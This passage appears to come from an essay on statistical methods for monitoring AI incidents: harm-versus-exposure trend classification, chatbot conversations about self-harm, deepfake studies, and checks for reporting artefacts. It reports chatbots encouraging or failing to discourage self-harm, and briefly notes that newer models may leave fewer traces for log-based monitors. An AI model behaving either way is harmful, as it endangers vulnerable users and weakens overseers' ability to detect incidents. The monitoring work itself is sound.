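They conclude that experts should determine the phase, using the statistics as one input. To demonstrate this, they read the incident reports and identified Waymo's arrival in California, the expansion of its rival Cruise in 2022 and Cruise's withdrawal after an accident in 2023. This is a sensible use of the reports, but they did this after analysing the state's records, so it does not show that experts without those records would reach the same conclusions.

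*A pragmatic classification framework for AI incident monitoring* estimates harm and exposure separately. The analyst first defines who is at risk, what exposes them, which event counts as harm and what period to cover, then estimates total harm and total exposure in two periods. These estimates use direct measurements if they exist, combinations of partial sources if not, and expert judgement as a last resort. If even the order of magnitude is unclear, the analyst declines to answer. Otherwise, the analyst bases the classification on the trends in exposure and in harm per unit of exposure.

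| | Exposure rising | Exposure falling |
|---|---|---|
| Harm per exposure rising | Escalating | Concentrating |
| Harm per exposure falling | Mitigating | Receding |

The main example concerns US conversations in which someone seeks support from a chatbot about suicide or self-harm. A conversation counts as harmful if the chatbot encourages self-harm or fails to discourage it. Matching entries in the AI Incident Database rose sixfold, from 2 for 2024 to 12 for 2025. Using OpenAI's published figures and estimates of chatbot use, the study estimates that there were 4 million such conversations in 2024 and 12 million in 2025, of which 2.4 million and 4 million were harmful. The number of harmful conversations therefore rose, but their share fell from 60% to 33%. The study classifies the trend as mitigating, with a probability of 58.6%, compared with 31.6% for unclassifiable and 9.8% for escalating.

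These probabilities depend on uncertainty ranges that the researchers chose by judgement, and on treating the errors in harm and exposure as independent. The errors are not independent, because the study calculated harm by multiplying the number of conversations by the share of poor responses in OpenAI's tests. An error in the number of conversations therefore cancels out when harm is divided by conversations. The fall in harm per conversation comes entirely from OpenAI's test results, which the study applies to every company's chatbots, so the true fall was smaller if other companies' chatbots improved less.

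The two studies also reach different conclusions about deepfakes. Abraham and colleagues found a lasting rise from March 2022 that held when they varied their model's settings. They measured exposure by the popularity of deepfake software on GitHub, a code-sharing site. The other study could not classify deepfake scams, because attackers do not reveal how many people they target. The questions differ, since the first study covers all deepfake incidents and the second only scams. But a result that holds across model settings can still be wrong if the exposure measure or the reporting is misleading, and neither study had an independent record of deepfakes to check against. Public catalogues are useful for showing that a kind of harm exists and how it happens, but without measured exposure and stable reporting they are weak evidence that its rate has changed.

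### A real rise or better reporting

Better reporting has misled monitors before. Researchers building the Vaccine Safety Datalink's monitoring system tested it on an old whooping cough vaccine. Based on earlier studies, they expected this vaccine to cause more seizures than its replacement, but *Vaccine Safety Surveillance Systems* reports that it appeared to cause fewer. Recorded seizure rates had a strong trend over time, most likely because data collection had improved, and this distorted the comparison.

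One check is to look at conspicuous incidents, which nearly always become known, such as crashes with serious injuries or intrusions that the victim detects. Suppose a developer's reports of mild incidents triple from 30 to 90, while its reports of conspicuous ones go from 10 to 11. At equal exposure, the confidence interval for the ratio of the two conspicuous-incident rates is 0.42 to 2.9, so that rate did not triple. Better reporting is then a likely explanation for the rise in mild incidents, but a new model might also cause more mild incidents without causing more severe ones.

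Drug-safety researchers use a related check called a negative control, an outcome that the drug cannot affect. If its recorded rate changes too, the cause must lie in the data. *Adjusting for both sequential testing and systematic error in safety surveillance* combines MaxSPRT with a correction for such errors. An AI developer could similarly track faults in a model version it has stopped changing. If reports about that version double with no change in how people use it, the share of faults that get reported has probably doubled.

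A developer that has kept its logs can make a better comparison by running the same search on old and new data. Suppose last year's search found 3 incidents, and this year's improved search found 9 in the same number of runs. The developer runs the improved search on last year's logs and finds 8. The rate ratio falls from 3 to 1.1, with an interval of 0.39 to 3.4, and nearly all of the apparent rise came from the better search. *A pragmatic classification framework for AI incident monitoring* makes the general point that stable biases cancel between periods only if the method of measurement stays fixed. For a search by a language model, that means keeping the same model version, instructions, filter and definition of an incident. The comparison still fails if the newer models being monitored leave fewer visible signs of what they did, because the same search then finds a smaller share of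 their incidents.

Repeated audits can measure that share. Planted cases or random samples, reviewed in the same way each year, can be used to estimate the detection probability, and auditors with access to confirmed incidents can check how many the developer published. Suppose the audits show that half of incidents reached the public count in the first year and 90% in the second. Dividing the apparent tripling by 0.9 / 0.5 = 1.8 gives a rate ratio of 1.7, with an interval of 0.42 to 9.6 before allowing for errors in the audits. If each year's audit covered 40 incidents, those errors would widen the interval only slightly, because most of the uncertainty comes from having just 3 reports in the first year and 9 in the second. A developer with so few incidents would gain more from extending the fixed search to more years of logs than from enlarging the audits.
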